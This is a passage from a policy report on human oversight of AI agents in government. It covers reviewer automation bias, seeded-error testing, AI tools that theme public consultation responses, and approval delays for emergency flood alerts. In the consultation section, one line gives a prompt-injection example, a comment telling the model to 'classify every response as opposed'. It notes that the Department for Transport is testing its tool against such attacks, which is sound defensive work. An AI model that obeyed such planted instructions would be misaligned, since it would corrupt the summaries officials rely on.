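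Green proposes to replace human oversight with institutional oversight as the main safeguard. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and produce evidence that any human oversight it proposes works. It could adopt the system only after the public had reviewed and approved this justification through a democratic process. The housing office would have to test officials on files with known mistakes before buying the system, and publish the results even if the officials caught only 40% of the mistakes.

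The best reply to Green is that some reviewers do correct serious errors. De-Arteaga and colleagues reported in 2020 that child-welfare screeners in one American county overrode many recommendations based on risk scores that a technical fault had miscalculated. The people classifying birds also did well. If reviewers can do this in some settings, a general claim that people cannot oversee algorithms is too strong, and removing reviewers could let through mistakes they would have stopped.

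Green also discusses the screeners, and the example fits his proposal quite well. He asks agencies to show that their oversight works, and an agency with screeners like these could do so. When there is no evidence either way, most of the policies he criticises assume that a reviewer helps, whereas Green would assume that the reviewer does not help until the agency shows otherwise.

Green's alternative, institutional review, also has weaknesses. An agency that wants to buy a system has an incentive to design an easy test. Few members of the public will read a technical justification, and a vote in favour can lend legitimacy to a bad system just as a reviewer's signature can. The review happens before the agent starts work, so it cannot take account of details in a particular file. It seems better to require Green's test before relying on officials than to replace officials with it.

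### Remedies and their limits

The simplest way to limit a recommendation's influence is to hide it until the official has formed a view. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this and similar designs in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), an experiment with 199 people. Some participants had to decide before they saw the AI's advice, while others had to ask for it or wait for it. These designs reduced reliance on wrong advice compared with simply showing the advice and an explanation. But people liked them less, and staff find ways around procedures that annoy them.

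In the housing case, hiding the recommendation is not enough, because an official who relies on the agent's summary still won't know about the aunt. The official would have to start from the original records, which would use up most of the time the agent was supposed to save. A compromise is for officials to decide a random sample of files from the original records, without the agent's help, and for the office to compare their decisions with the agent's recommendations. This also gives officials regular practice at working without the agent.

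Adding a second reviewer can increase the number of wrong decisions. Suppose a second person also reviews all 10,000 cases, with the same skill as the first, and either reviewer can change the recommendation. If they work independently, together they catch 64% of the agent's mistakes, which leaves 180. But they also wrongly change almost 4% of the correct recommendations, which adds about 376 mistakes. The total is about 556 wrong decisions, compared with 490 with one reviewer and 500 with none.

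The office can avoid this by treating a disagreement as a reason to reopen the records, not as an automatic override. Even then, two people who read the same summary are not independent, and each may relax because the other is checking. *Automation Bias and Errors* (Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, 2000) found that two-person crews in a simulated flight task made about as many automation-related errors as people working alone. A second reviewer is more useful if they see something different, such as the original records without the agent's summary.

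Protected time means guaranteeing officials a minimum amount of time for certain files and not counting those files towards a target. It directly addresses the pressures that Spatola and the Polish clerks describe. Most of the other remedies probably depend on it, since an official with three minutes cannot form an independent view of a file. But it does not ensure careful review, because an official may spend the extra time rereading the agent's summary. It is also expensive, so an office will have to reserve it for some actions.

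The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and complained that they never found out whether their decisions had been right. The EU Policy Lab therefore recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. For example, a housing official who later learns that an applicant's aunt had a spare room may look for relatives next time.

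### Measuring the reviewers

An office has to know whether any of this is working. IMDA suggests tracking the override rate, and warns that a low one may be a sign of rubber-stamping. As with the 3% rate in the discussion of Article 22, it may equally be a sign of a good agent. These two invented offices each handle 10,000 cases and have exactly the same override rate, 3.9%:

| | Office A | Office B |
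|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations from the agent | 500 | 400 |
| Wrong recommendations that reviewers correct | 200 | 390 |
| Correct recommendations that reviewers spoil | 190 | 0 |
| Total overrides | 390 | 390 |
| Wrong final decisions | 490 | 10 |

A manager who looked only at the override rate could not tell these offices apart. Setting a target for overrides would make matters worse, because the easiest way to reach it is to change recommendations that were right. Changes in the rate are a little more informative. If the rate halves in a month when nobody has updated the agent and the applications are much the same, the officials are probably the cause.

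IMDA also suggests measuring response times, since quick answers may indicate automation bias or fatigue. But a quick answer may also come from an experienced official with a simple file, or from a clearer approval screen. A slow answer is no more reliable as a sign, because the official may have left the file open while doing something else. Response times are useful mainly at the extreme, such as when an official approves a 60-page file in eight seconds without having read it.

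IMDA also suggests looking for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from their colleagues', which may identify someone who has stopped paying attention. But if only one reviewer in an office is still paying attention, this method will flag that person instead.

An office can measure its officials' catch rate by placing known errors among real cases and counting how many they notice. Airports already test baggage screeners this way. Software inserts an image of a weapon into the X-ray of an ordinary bag, then tells the screener whether they spotted it. Spatola also wants agencies to test whether users can still detect failures after long exposure to a system.

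A housing office that tests its officials with planted errors would need an approval system that recognises the test cases and books nothing if an official approves one. The tests must not delay real applicants. Officials should know that the office plants errors, but not where. If managers punish every miss, officials will protect themselves by rejecting more recommendations, including correct ones. The office should therefore also include files that experienced caseworkers have found correct, and measure how many of them officials wrongly reject.

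A test that plants errors for officials to catch needs enough of them to estimate the catch rate precisely. If officials catch 8 of 20 planted errors, the true catch rate could plausibly be between about 22% and 61%. If they catch 80 of 200, the range narrows to roughly 33% to 47%.

Once the office has estimates of d and f, it can use the override rate, r, to estimate the agent's error rate as (r − f) / (d − f). For Office A, this gives (3.9% − 2%) / (40% − 2%) = 5%, which matches the 500 mistakes in the table.

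The calculation is accurate only if officials catch seeded errors at the same rate as real ones. A wrong date or a payment with an extra zero is easy for staff to invent and for officials to spot. An omission, such as a missing aunt, is harder to invent and to notice. Suppose officials catch 40% of the seeded errors but only 20% of the agent's real ones. With the same override rate, the agent's error rate would be about 10.6% rather than 5%, and the office would be making more than 1,000 wrong decisions, compared with its own estimate of 490.

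## How can officials use agents to analyse feedback on policy?

Omissions are also the main danger when officials use AI to read public comments on a proposed policy. UK government departments run several hundred consultations a year, in which they publish a proposal and invite anyone to comment. Some consultations receive more than 100,000 responses. Traditionally, officials or contractors read the responses, list the recurring themes and count how many people raised each one. This can take months and cost up to £100,000 per consultation, according to the government page *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*.

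Suppose the city housing office proposes to ring a parent of each applicant under 18 instead of asking for a parent's signed statement. It asks for comments and receives 5,000. Most concern cost, speed or fraud. Three youth workers warn that the call would tell a violent parent that the child is trying to leave home. Their warning could be decisive, but only if it reaches the official responsible for the policy.

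### Consult's three steps

The Incubator for AI, a team in the UK government, built a tool called Consult for this work. It has three steps:

1. **Generating themes.** A language model lists the themes in each batch of responses. The software then merges duplicates and rewords the themes neutrally, so "calls would be too slow" might become "speed of the process". It records separately whether each response supports the proposal.
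2. **Signing off the themes.** The policy team reads the proposed themes with some example responses, and can add, merge, reword or remove themes.
3. **Mapping responses to themes.** The model assigns each response to the approved themes that it mentions. Officials can check and correct these assignments, and a dashboard shows how often each theme appears.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's official transparency record for the tool, *Consult* (May 2025), states that Consult "makes no decisions". That is formally correct, but the themes determine what officials notice. If the youth workers' warning is grouped with 600 complaints about staff time under "concerns about phone calls", an official who reads only the dashboard will not learn that a child could be in danger.

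Consult is an AI-assisted workflow rather than an agent, because programmers fixed the order of its steps. A more autonomous agent might pick out the warning, search for evidence on how violent parents trace their children, email the youth workers a follow-up question and draft an alternative policy.

Some of this is already feasible. In *How can LLMs Support Policy Researchers?*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used a chatbot to interview 1,058 American adults about the economic effects of AI, and used software to extract themes from the transcripts. They also gave a prototype of the software to 11 policy researchers, who saw it as a quick, rough input to their work. Liu and colleagues present the method as a complement to surveys and ordinary interviews.

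Follow-up questions create new evidence, so their wording can influence the result. If an agent writes only to people whose comments it finds unclear, it gives those people a second chance to make their case. An official should therefore approve the questions and the list of recipients before the agent sends anything. An agent has even more influence when it drafts policy options, because it can affect the choice by leaving one out.

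### What an F1 score measures

Evaluations of these tools usually report an F1 score, which measures how closely the tool's themes match a human reviewer's. It combines precision, the share of the tool's themes that the reviewer also chose, with recall, the share of the reviewer's themes that the tool found:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For example, someone writes that phone calls would endanger children and take up too much staff time. The reviewer assigns the themes "safety" and "staff time", but the tool assigns only "staff time". Its precision is 1, because its one theme is correct. Its recall is 0.5, because it found one of the two themes. The F1 score is 2 × 1 × 0.5 / 1.5, or about 0.67. Evaluators calculate an F1 score for each response and take the average.

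The score would also be 0.67 if the tool had found "safety" and missed "staff time", although that mistake would matter much less.

### Consult in Scotland

*Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) tested Consult on a live Scottish Government consultation about regulating non-surgical cosmetic procedures. Six officials reviewed the themes Consult had assigned to responses. They made no changes to 60% of responses, and the average F1 score was 0.76. The median review took 23 seconds. Officials added themes 1,671 times and removed them 763 times, so Consult missed themes more often than it wrongly assigned them.

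Makinson and colleagues argue that policymakers care more about the order of the themes than the exact counts, and that the officials' corrections barely changed the order. The order mostly held, but there were exceptions. For the question they chose as an illustration, Consult put theme A first, with 318 responses to theme B's 277. After the corrections, B came first with 329 and A had 250. In each of two other questions, one theme moved five places.

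Consult was also poor at recognising when a response did not fit the list of themes. It used the label "Other" 47 times, while the officials used it 793 times. Some of the officials' uses were mistakes. But when the officials looked again, they found that Consult's original long list had covered most of the points missing from the shorter final list.

The policy team found signing off the themes the hardest part. It took several rounds and did not get easier with practice. Some officials worried that the themes had to be perfect because nobody could edit them afterwards. The team started with three example responses per theme and had to ask for more. They still made useful changes. For example, Consult had proposed a single theme for all the characteristics that equality law protects, such as age and disability, and the officials split it up because they needed to know which groups people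 were worried about.

### Agreement with reviewers who saw the answer

The Scottish officials saw Consult's themes before choosing their own, so automation bias may have raised the score. An earlier trial, described in DSIT's record, compared an older version of Consult and two policy advisers against a senior adviser's labels. Consult matched the senior adviser's themes 62% of the time, and the two advisers did so 70% to 73% of the time. The advisers took six hours over work that Consult did in three minutes, and made procedural errors, such as skipping a response, in about 2.5% of cases.

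*Consult Evaluation* (2025), a much larger study by the Incubator for AI for the Department for Work and Pensions, used 125 reviewers and a consultation on disability benefits. Reviewers left 73% of Consult's mappings unchanged. The F1 score between Consult and the reviewers was 0.816, compared with 0.710 between two people reviewing the same responses. The Incubator concludes that Consult agreed with the reviewers more than the reviewers agreed with each other.

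That result is less impressive than it would be if everyone had worked independently, because both reviewers started from Consult's answer. Two people who edit the same draft will often end up closer to the draft than to each other. Suppose Consult assigns a response to "cost", one reviewer adds "speed" and the other adds "safety". Each reviewer's F1 score is 0.67 against Consult but only 0.5 against the other reviewer. Consult appears to be the most reliable of the three, even though both reviewers thought it had missed something.

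The Department for Transport built a similar system with the Alan Turing Institute. The department's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) reports that the tool scored 0.75 when compared with reviewers who had not seen its answers, and 0.93 when compared with reviewers who had. The two tests used different questions, so seeing the tool's answers may explain only part of the gap.

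| Test of mapping | Had reviewers seen the tool's answers? | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Consult, Scottish Government | Yes | 0.76 |
| Consult, Department for Work and Pensions | Yes | 0.82 |
| Two reviewers compared, Department for Work and Pensions | Yes, both | 0.71 |
| Consultation Analysis Tool, 11 questions | No | 0.75 |
| Consultation Analysis Tool, 7 live questions | Yes | 0.93 |

### 22 hours for 50,000 responses

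The Independent Water Commission, which reviewed the water industry in England and Wales, used Consult to sort the responses to its call for evidence. The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* reports that Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses in about two hours for £240, and that experts needed 22 hours to check the results.

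22 hours is about 1.6 seconds for each of the 50,000 responses, which is too short to read a sentence, so the experts must have checked something smaller than the full set. The Independent Water Commission's *interim summary of responses* describes an evaluation that compared Consult with human reviewers on a sample. If the experts worked at the Scottish median of 23 seconds per response, they would have covered about 3,400 responses in 22 hours, or 7% of the total, and half as many if two people read each one.

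A sample of that size is enough to estimate the mapping's average accuracy. The Department for Transport reports that Consult scored 0.79 and 0.82 in this evaluation, and that the groups of human reviewers agreed with each other less. But experts probably did not check most of the 50,000 responses. A random sample of 3,400 would have had about a 93% chance of missing an objection that only one person made.

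The government also publicised a simpler comparison. Greenberg reports on the technology news site DIGIT that Consult agreed with at least one of two expert groups almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55% of the time. This comparison favours Consult, because it could match either group, while each group could match only the other.

### The Consultation Analysis Tool

The Department for Transport's tool runs several models, or the same model several times, and combines the results. To generate themes, it shuffles the responses and analyses them repeatedly, then merges the lists of themes. It assigns a theme to a response only if most of the models choose it. It also looks for "golden insights", points that only a few people made but that could matter for the policy.

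Officials then read a random sample of responses and correct the list of themes, which took them between one and five hours per 100 responses. Checking how the tool maps responses to themes is optional, because the department thinks officials' time is better spent on the themes and on interpreting the results. This priority seems sensible, since the tool cannot assign a response to a theme that is not on the list.

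Without human help, the tool found 124 of the 165 themes that people had identified, or 75%. The share ranged from 57% to 85% depending on the question. In live use, 90% of the themes on the officials' final list came from the tool, but those officials had started from its suggestions.

The department estimates that the tool saves 50% to 70% of the cost of a medium-sized consultation and could save £1.5 million to £4 million a year. These figures assume that people would otherwise have analysed every response rigorously. Departments sometimes analyse only a sample of the responses to a very large consultation, so the real savings may be smaller. In those cases, the benefit is that the tool processes responses that officials would otherwise not have looked at.

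The tool gives officials a confidence interval for how common each theme is. The interval shows how much the figure might vary with a different set of similar responses, but it does not account for the tool's mistakes in mapping responses to themes. Officials could therefore see a narrow interval around a wrong figure. The department also tried using the model's certainty to find mistakes. This failed because the model's certainty was almost total every time, including when human reviewers thought the mapping was wrong.

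### Rare but decisive objections

The tool can have good average agreement and still miss the three youth workers. If it gets their responses completely wrong, the average F1 score across 5,000 responses falls by only 0.0006.

Tests of ranking can miss rare objections by design. In the benefits consultation, the Incubator excluded themes that appeared in fewer than 5% of responses, because small changes in their counts would move them several places. This is reasonable for a test of rankings, but the result contains no information about rare themes. Reviewers also marked 4.5% of responses, or roughly 3,200, as making a point that none of the listed themes covered. The Incubator took this low rate as reassurance that no common theme was missing. Those responses are also the best place for an official to start looking for rare objections. Consult did not have this label, so without human reviewers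 nobody would have known which responses to read.

Reading a small random sample doesn't solve the problem either. The Department for Transport calculates how many responses officials should read to be about 95% confident of seeing every main theme. In its example, a consultation with 5,000 responses and 15 themes needs a sample of 120. The calculation assumes that every theme appears in at least 5% of responses. A random sample of 120 has about a 7% chance of including a response from any of the three youth workers.

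The search for golden insights is valuable, but its measured recall of 90% may overstate the share it finds. The score counts an insight as missed only if officials added it, and officials who read a small sample would seldom find one that the tool had overlooked.

The housing office could test the tool much as it tests its officials. It could plant 20 rare but serious objections in a copy of the responses and count how many the tool flags to an official. Some should be badly written or mention the danger only in passing, because real objections may not be clearly labelled.

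The office should also check whether the tool works equally well for different groups. In the benefits consultation, the share of responses that fitted no theme was almost identical for people with and without a disability (4.41% and 4.39%). The Department for Transport found no systematic differences in mapping accuracy between demographic groups. However, its participants came from an online research panel, and it could not test accuracy for people over 70 or people with no qualifications because too few took part.

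### Using disagreement to choose what people read

Officials can also find responses that need human review by giving them to several models and looking for disagreement. Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) tried this in *When Models Disagree*, using 1,260 public comments about a US proposal that shops accepting food benefits should stock a wider range of food. On 150 comments that the researchers had labelled, four models were 93% to 96% accurate at identifying whether a comment supported the proposal.

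The models agreed much less on what the comments were about. When they could describe the main argument in their own words, all four gave the same theme for only 1.4% of comments. For example, a convenience store worker wrote that rules on minimum stock would cause fresh food to spoil. One model called this "inventory waste", and others called it a burden on small businesses. Both descriptions are fair, but an official who reads "inventory waste" might lower the minimum stock, while one who reads "small business impact" might exempt small shops.

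This version of the method would send almost every comment to a person, so it is too sensitive to help officials choose which ones to read. When the models had to choose from 17 themes that experts had written, full agreement rose to 29.9%. The models still chose three or four different themes for 12.4% of comments, and for another 8.7% they disagreed about whether the writer supported the proposal. Those two groups make up about a fifth of the comments, which is a manageable share for officials to read first.

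Fixed categories can also hide disagreement. If the housing office's list has no theme for danger from parents, all four models might agree on "concerns about phone calls". Najera and colleagues similarly argue that the experts' categories suppressed deep disagreement without resolving it. Their study covered one proposal, and one person did the close comparison of 40 comments, sometimes choosing a description that none of the models had produced. The office should therefore also read some of the comments on which the models agree.

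### Organised campaigns and machine-written comments

People choose whether to respond to a consultation, so those who do are not a representative sample of the public. If a campaign persuades 3,000 supporters to send the same letter to the housing office, the letter's theme will probably top the ranking. Officials should know that 3,000 people cared enough to send it, but it is still one argument. The office should group identical letters, count them separately, and read one copy carefully, along with anything that individual senders added.

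Some campaigns produce much more varied responses. The consultation on disability benefits received responses through a campaign website whose questions included how losing a benefit would affect the person's life. Reviewers found these answers hard to classify, and the F1 score for agreement between two reviewers was only about 0.48. The Independent Water Commission considered responses to two campaigns' surveys where the survey questions matched its own.

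Comments can also be fake. In 2021 New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments that the US communications regulator received on internet rules in 2017 were fake. Many used repeated text, which made them easier to detect. A language model can now write thousands of comments that make the same argument in different words.

Officials should assess the arguments in comments separately from the number of comments. If an anonymous comment explains how a phone call could endanger a child, officials can check the claim regardless of whether a person or a machine wrote it. Rejecting comments that sound machine-written would be a mistake, because someone with poor English may use a chatbot to express a real concern. But officials should not report 10,000 unverified comments as the views of 10,000 people.

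A comment may also contain instructions to the model, such as "classify every response as opposed". The Department for Transport is testing its tool against such attacks.

### The duty to consider responses

UK courts judge public consultations by four rules, known as the Gunning principles after a 1985 case about school closures in the London borough of Brent. A public body must consult while its proposals are still at a formative stage, give people enough information to respond intelligently, and allow them enough time. It must then conscientiously take the responses into account before it decides. The Supreme Court endorsed these principles in *Moseley v Haringey* in 2014.

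The fourth principle does not require a minister to read 50,000 responses. Ministers have long relied on officials' summaries. In 2005 the Court of Appeal upheld a ban on kava-kava, a herbal remedy, although the minister had not seen all the evidence. But the court held that a minister must know enough to make an informed judgement, and that officials' knowledge does not automatically count as the minister's. A decision may therefore be unlawful if the summary leaves out a decisive objection, whether a person or a model wrote the summary.

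It is less clear how much of the reading officials can leave to software. In its record, DSIT acknowledges legal concerns about "the need for all responses to be appropriately read and considered". A department that can show which responses people read, and how it chose them, will be better able to answer these concerns than one that can show only an F1 score.

### Where sign-off belongs

Officials do not need to approve the mapping of each response, because scattered mistakes in mapping rarely change a policy. Their approval is more useful at four other points:

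| What a person signs off | What that person should see first | Who should sign |
|---|---|---|
| The themes | A random sample of responses, read before the AI's list, then the long list as well as the short one | An official who knows the policy |
| Minority and high-stakes submissions | The full text of rare insights, responses that fit no theme, responses on which models disagree, and any warning about safety, rights or legality | Someone who knows the subject, such as a youth worker for the housing proposal |
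| The account of public opinion | Counts with campaigns shown separately, and links from each claim to the original responses | The official responsible for the published summary |
| The policy choice | The serious objections with a reply to each, and a set of options that includes leaving the policy alone | The minister, councillors or other authorised decision-maker |

Officials should be able to change the themes after signing them off. If an official finds the youth workers' warning while reading the high-stakes submissions, the office should add a theme for danger from parents and run the mapping again to find out whether anyone else raised it. The Water Commission reportedly processed 50,000 responses in two hours for £240, so there is little reason to avoid a second run.

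## How can emergency planning keep human approval without costly delay?

Most emergency work happens long before the emergency, when officials still have time to check what an agent has prepared. During the emergency itself, a flood warning that goes out even ten minutes late may be too late for some people, whereas an office can rerun a consultation analysis the following week if an official finds a missing theme.

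### Planning and response

Before a flood, an agent could draft an evacuation plan, test it against scenarios such as a closed bridge or a failed phone network, and search a city's records for residents without cars. During the flood, it could draft a warning, recommend which streets to evacuate, and propose where to send the city's three rescue boats.

An official can take two weeks to approve a draft flood plan in a dry month without harming anyone. Careful approval also does more good at this stage, because a mistake in a plan affects every later response. Suppose the agent's list of people without transport leaves out a caravan park, because the residents are registered at other addresses. The buses will miss the park in every flood until somebody notices. An official with a free afternoon, unlike one with two minutes, can show the list to district nurses and bus drivers, who may know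 about the park.

Approval before an emergency can still be a formality. Texas required every youth camp to have a written emergency plan with evacuation procedures for each occupied building. Camp Mystic, a girls' summer camp in Kerr County, had a licence and passed its state inspections. The state's policy was to send an inspector trained in food safety. But the camp's written plan told campers to shelter in place during a flood and await instructions, according to the Texas Senate and House General Investigating Committees' *Report on the Camp Mystic Flood Disaster of July 4, 2025* (2026). The flood killed 25 campers, two counselors and the camp's co-executive director.

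An agent would be well suited to checking camps' emergency plans. Texas has since licensed nearly 300 camps under stricter rules, according to KSAT's *A year after deadly floods, Texas lawmakers haven’t addressed training* (2026). An agent could compare each plan with the rules and list the buildings that have no evacuation procedure. An inspector could confirm each gap by reading the plan, and would have months to find any the agent missed.

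### Hawaii: 38 minutes to correct a false alert

At 8:05 a.m. on 13 January 2018, a supervisor at the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency started an unannounced missile drill by playing a recording over the phone to three warning officers. The recording began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise", but it also included "this is not a drill". One officer later reported hearing only that sentence. At 8:07, that officer selected a live alert from a menu that also contained test alerts, and warned the whole state of an incoming ballistic missile. *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii* (Wiley, 2018) gives this account in the US communications regulator's preliminary findings. The regulator was unable to interview the officer.

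The software showed a confirmation prompt, but the prompt was the same for tests and live alerts and did not repeat the text of the message. A clearer prompt might have helped someone who had picked the wrong menu item, but it would not have stopped an officer who believed that a missile was coming. The other officers had heard the word "exercise", so the alert would probably not have gone out if one of them had needed to agree. The agency had no such rule at the time and introduced one afterwards.

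The agency realised its mistake almost immediately, because the officer's own phone sounded the alert at 8:08. At 8:12 it cancelled the alert, which stopped further transmission but left the message on people's phones. It posted a correction on social media at 8:20. Staff met at 8:27 to discuss sending a correction through the alert system, and rang the federal emergency agency at 8:30 to check which category of message to use. Everyone on the call agreed within 45 seconds. That correction went out at 8:45.

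Consultation therefore took up very little of the 38 minutes. The agency had never expected to send a false alert, so it had no procedure or text ready for correcting one. Any office that lets an AI agent send warnings needs an approved correction message ready from the start.

### Kerr County: an approval that took one minute

The flood that struck Camp Mystic killed at least 117 people in Kerr County on 4 July 2025. The timeline below combines the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Review of the National Weather Service’s Actions to Support Kerr County* (2026) with testimony to legislators that The Texas Tribune (2025) reported. CodeRED is a system the county used to alert people who had signed up.

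| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1:14 a.m. | The National Weather Service sends a flash flood warning to phones, radio and television in parts of the county, including the community of Hunt |
| 2:53 a.m. | An inn near Camp Mystic reports high water to the sheriff's dispatch centre |
| About 3:00 a.m. | The river reaches flood stage at Hunt |
| 3:39 to 3:43 a.m. | Forecasters try to ring the county's emergency management coordinator and the sheriff's office, without success |
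| 3:57 a.m. | Camp Mystic calls for help |
| 4:03 a.m. | Forecasters upgrade the warning to a flash flood emergency |
| 4:22 a.m. | A volunteer fire chief asks for a CodeRED alert |
| 4:23 a.m. | A sergeant approves the request |
| About 5:01 a.m. | The CodeRED alert goes out, according to the sheriff |
| 6:19 a.m. | Forecasters reach the coordinator |

Approval added to the delay, but it took only about one minute. In a recording that CBS News reviewed, the dispatcher answers the request with "Stand by, we have to get that approved with our supervisor." After the approval, the alert did not go out for almost 40 more minutes.

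Sources disagree about how long the delay was. City records cited in The Texas Tribune's *As the floods hit, Kerrville officials’ messages show lack of information* (2025) show that the local police chief received the alert at 5:02, which supports the sheriff's account. Texas Public Radio's *Texts among officials show confusion about missing campers during July 4 floods* (2026) reports an alert at 4:40 that reached 1,113 users, while KSAT (2025) had seen no record of an alert before 5:34. Whichever time is correct, most of the delay came after the sergeant had said yes.

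The dispatchers were most likely too busy to send the alert. Two people were working in the dispatch centre. Within a few hours the team had dealt with over 100 emergency calls and 615 radio messages, and one dispatcher had spent 24 minutes on the phone to two children in a flooding cabin, according to The Kerr County Lead's *Kerr County officials detail response to deadly July 4 flood*. An approval layer that sent the alert as soon as the sergeant approved it would have avoided most of the delay and still left the decision to a human.

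Sending the CodeRED alert as soon as it was requested would not have saved everyone. The river had swept away some of the campers by about 4 a.m., before anyone asked for the alert, and CodeRED reached only subscribers. The better opportunity came three hours earlier, at 1:14 a.m. The county's emergency plan called for "High Readiness" after a flash flood warning, which could include notifying the public and evacuating low-lying areas. But the county judge, who leads emergency management in a Texas county, was out of town, and the coordinator was at home ill. Both later testified that they had slept through the early hours of the flood. Legislative investigators found that the coordinator had "no delegate at the watch".

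The coordinator told legislators that the forecasts had looked much like earlier ones that were not followed by a flood. The judge said nobody could have foreseen this flood with the available detection systems. They may be right about its size, but they did have a warning of flash flooding. In neighbouring Kendall County, the coordinator was uneasy enough to be watching the weather at midnight, and opened the emergency operations centre at 4 a.m.

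### A test for the delay

A simple calculation can help an office tell whether it needs a second person to approve an alert, as Hawaii did, or needs to send the alert sooner, as Kerr County did.

Let p be the chance that a proposed warning is right, and c the share of false warnings that the approver stops. F is the harm done by a false warning, t is the delay in minutes, and H is the harm done by each minute's delay to a correct warning. Approval prevents harm only when the warning is false, so its expected benefit is (1 − p)cF. Delay does harm only when the warning is right, so its expected cost is ptH. If the approver never blocks a correct warning, approval is worth its delay when:

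(1 − p)cF > ptH

F and H are hard to measure separately, but the result depends only on their ratio. Officials can therefore ask how many minutes' delay to a real warning would do as much harm as one false warning. Suppose a city decides on 20 minutes for a night-time flood warning, and expects the approver to stop half of the false ones. The longest delay worth accepting is then ((1 − p) / p) × 0.5 × 20 minutes:

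| Chance that the warning is right (p) | Longest delay worth accepting |
|---|---|
| 50% | 10 minutes |
| 80% | 2 minutes 30 seconds |
| 90% | 1 minute 7 seconds |
| 95% | 32 seconds |
| 99% | 6 seconds |

With an agent at 80%, a two-minute check is worthwhile, but a five-minute check does twice as much harm as good. If the agent improves to 95%, even the two-minute check is too slow.

The assumption that approvers never block a correct warning overstates the benefit of approval. Suppose they wrongly block 2% of correct warnings, and each blocked warning does as much harm as a two-hour delay. At p = 80%, these mistakes cancel nearly all the benefit of approval, and the longest acceptable delay falls from two and a half minutes to about six seconds.

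H also changes during the emergency. The warning at 1:14 a.m. gave Hunt an estimated 106 minutes before the river reached flood stage, so a five-minute check would have taken less than 5% of the available time. Kerrville, further downstream, had 26 minutes' notice from the first phone alert that covered it, and the same check would have taken nearly a fifth of that. An office has more time for careful checks early in an emergency, provided somebody is awake to do them.

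In Hawaii, the test strongly supports requiring a second officer's approval. Suppose that one such call in 1,000 signalled a real attack, and that a colleague in the same room could stop 90% of false alerts in ten seconds. Approval would then be worthwhile unless a minute's delay in a real attack did more than about 5,400 times as much harm as a false alert. In Kerr County, water was covering a state highway by 4:22 a.m. and a family had been calling for rescue from a roof, so p was close to 100%. Even the sergeant's one-minute delay would probably fail the test, although it was a small part of what went wrong.

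### Where the value of p comes from

An agent's own confidence is a poor guide to p. The office needs a record of how often the agent's warnings are right, and live use doesn't necessarily produce one. The US Department of Energy, for example, uses an AI tool to speed up reports on incidents at its nuclear and other sites, according to FedScoop's *DOT considers taking humans out of the AI loop*. The article describes the tool in operation rather than a trial of it, and gives no error count or comparison with reports written by staff. It is therefore evidence that the department found the tool worth using, but not that the reports are accurate. The tool also reports on emergencies rather than deciding how to respond to them.

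A city could run its own trial on past storms. It would give the agent the forecasts, river readings and emergency calls in the order they arrived, and record when the agent proposed a warning and for which streets. Duty officers would work through the same storms without the agent. The city should also test a fixed rule, such as warning whenever the river rises by a certain amount, because the agent may do no better. It would then count the false warnings, missed floods and minutes lost under each of the three methods.

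Most of the storms used to test an agent should be ones that did not cause a flood, because an agent that always proposes a warning would score perfectly on a test made up only of disasters. The Kerr County coordinator had difficulty telling the forecast before the flood apart from earlier, harmless ones, so an agent would have to show that it can recognise the harmless ones.

The same FedScoop article quotes Ankur Saini, a technology chief at the US Department of Transportation, who says that if people stay in the loop, "your human will always be your limiting factor". He was talking about inspecting lorry companies, and proposed handing over only benign decisions. In Kerr County, the limiting factor was a shortage of people to send the message and keep watch. An agency can automate those jobs without automating the decision to warn.

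### Standing authorisation

A standing authorisation, permission given in advance for a defined class of actions within stated limits, moves the slow part of approval to a time when delay is cheap. Officials argue about the trigger and the wording in March, and the software applies them at 3 a.m. in July. An authorisation for an invented riverside city might look like this:

| Term | What officials agree beforehand |
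|---|---|
| Trigger | A flash flood warning is in force, and the river has risen a metre in 15 minutes at either of two gauges |
| Message | While the roads are dry: walk uphill now. Once water covers them: go upstairs and do not drive |
| Area | The caravan park and four streets marked on a published map |
| Duration | One alert, repeated every 20 minutes for up to two hours |
| Cancellation | The duty officer has 60 seconds to stop the first alert, and can send a prepared correction later |
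| Expiry | The permission ends on 31 October unless officials renew it |

Ordinary software should check the trigger, since comparing two river levels requires no judgement. The agent can help with less structured evidence, such as the log of emergency calls. If three callers on the same road mention rising water, it could alert the duty officer before the gauges reach the trigger. A warning based on the calls would need the officer's approval because it falls outside the standing authorisation.

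The two messages are necessary because advice to leave can be correct early in a flood and deadly once the water has risen. The investigators concluded that Camp Mystic's campers could have walked the short distance to higher ground at any time between the 1:14 a.m. warning and about 3 a.m. Later, floodwater swept the vehicle that was probably carrying all the campers from one cabin into the river.

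With a cancellation period, the duty officer is on the loop for that one alert, because it goes out unless the officer cancels it. In ordinary administration an unanswered request should lapse, but here officials have already approved the alert, and the officer's silence delays it by only a minute. At p = 90%, the maximum delay in the earlier table is 67 seconds, so a 60-second period barely passes the test. At 95% it fails, and the city should send the alert immediately and rely on the correction.

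The weather service already works partly in this way. Its lowest grade of flash flood warning does not set off phone alerts. The forecast office responsible for Kerr County decided in advance to give all its flash flood warnings a higher grade because the area floods so easily. A forecaster still issues each warning but doesn't have to decide at 1 a.m. whether to wake people up. However, residents get more false alarms, and some may start to ignore the alerts, so that loss of trust should be included in F.

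A trigger can fail if its data are late or incomplete. Forecasters received river readings from Kerr County every 15 minutes, with a lag of six or seven minutes, so the latest figure could be about 22 minutes old. The South Fork of the river, where Camp Mystic stands, had no gauge upstream of Hunt. Community Impact (2025) reported that a witness told legislators Texas already has sirens that sound automatically when a river rises, but a siren connected to the gauge at Hunt would have done little for a camp five miles upstream.

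Kerr County has since put up sirens. A year after the flood, the new coordinator said he would decide when to sound them from forecasts and gauge readings, and that the exact protocols were still a "work in progress", according to Texas Public Radio's *Kerr County has new flood sirens* (2026). He was the only employee listed on his office's website. When the river flooded again that month, the county and the river authority said the sirens and other upgrades had helped keep the public informed (Salinas, 2026, *How new flood sirens and warning upgrades helped Kerr County*). That is encouraging, although it is the officials' own assessment. An agreed trigger for the sirens would protect the county if its coordinator were ill on the night of a flood.

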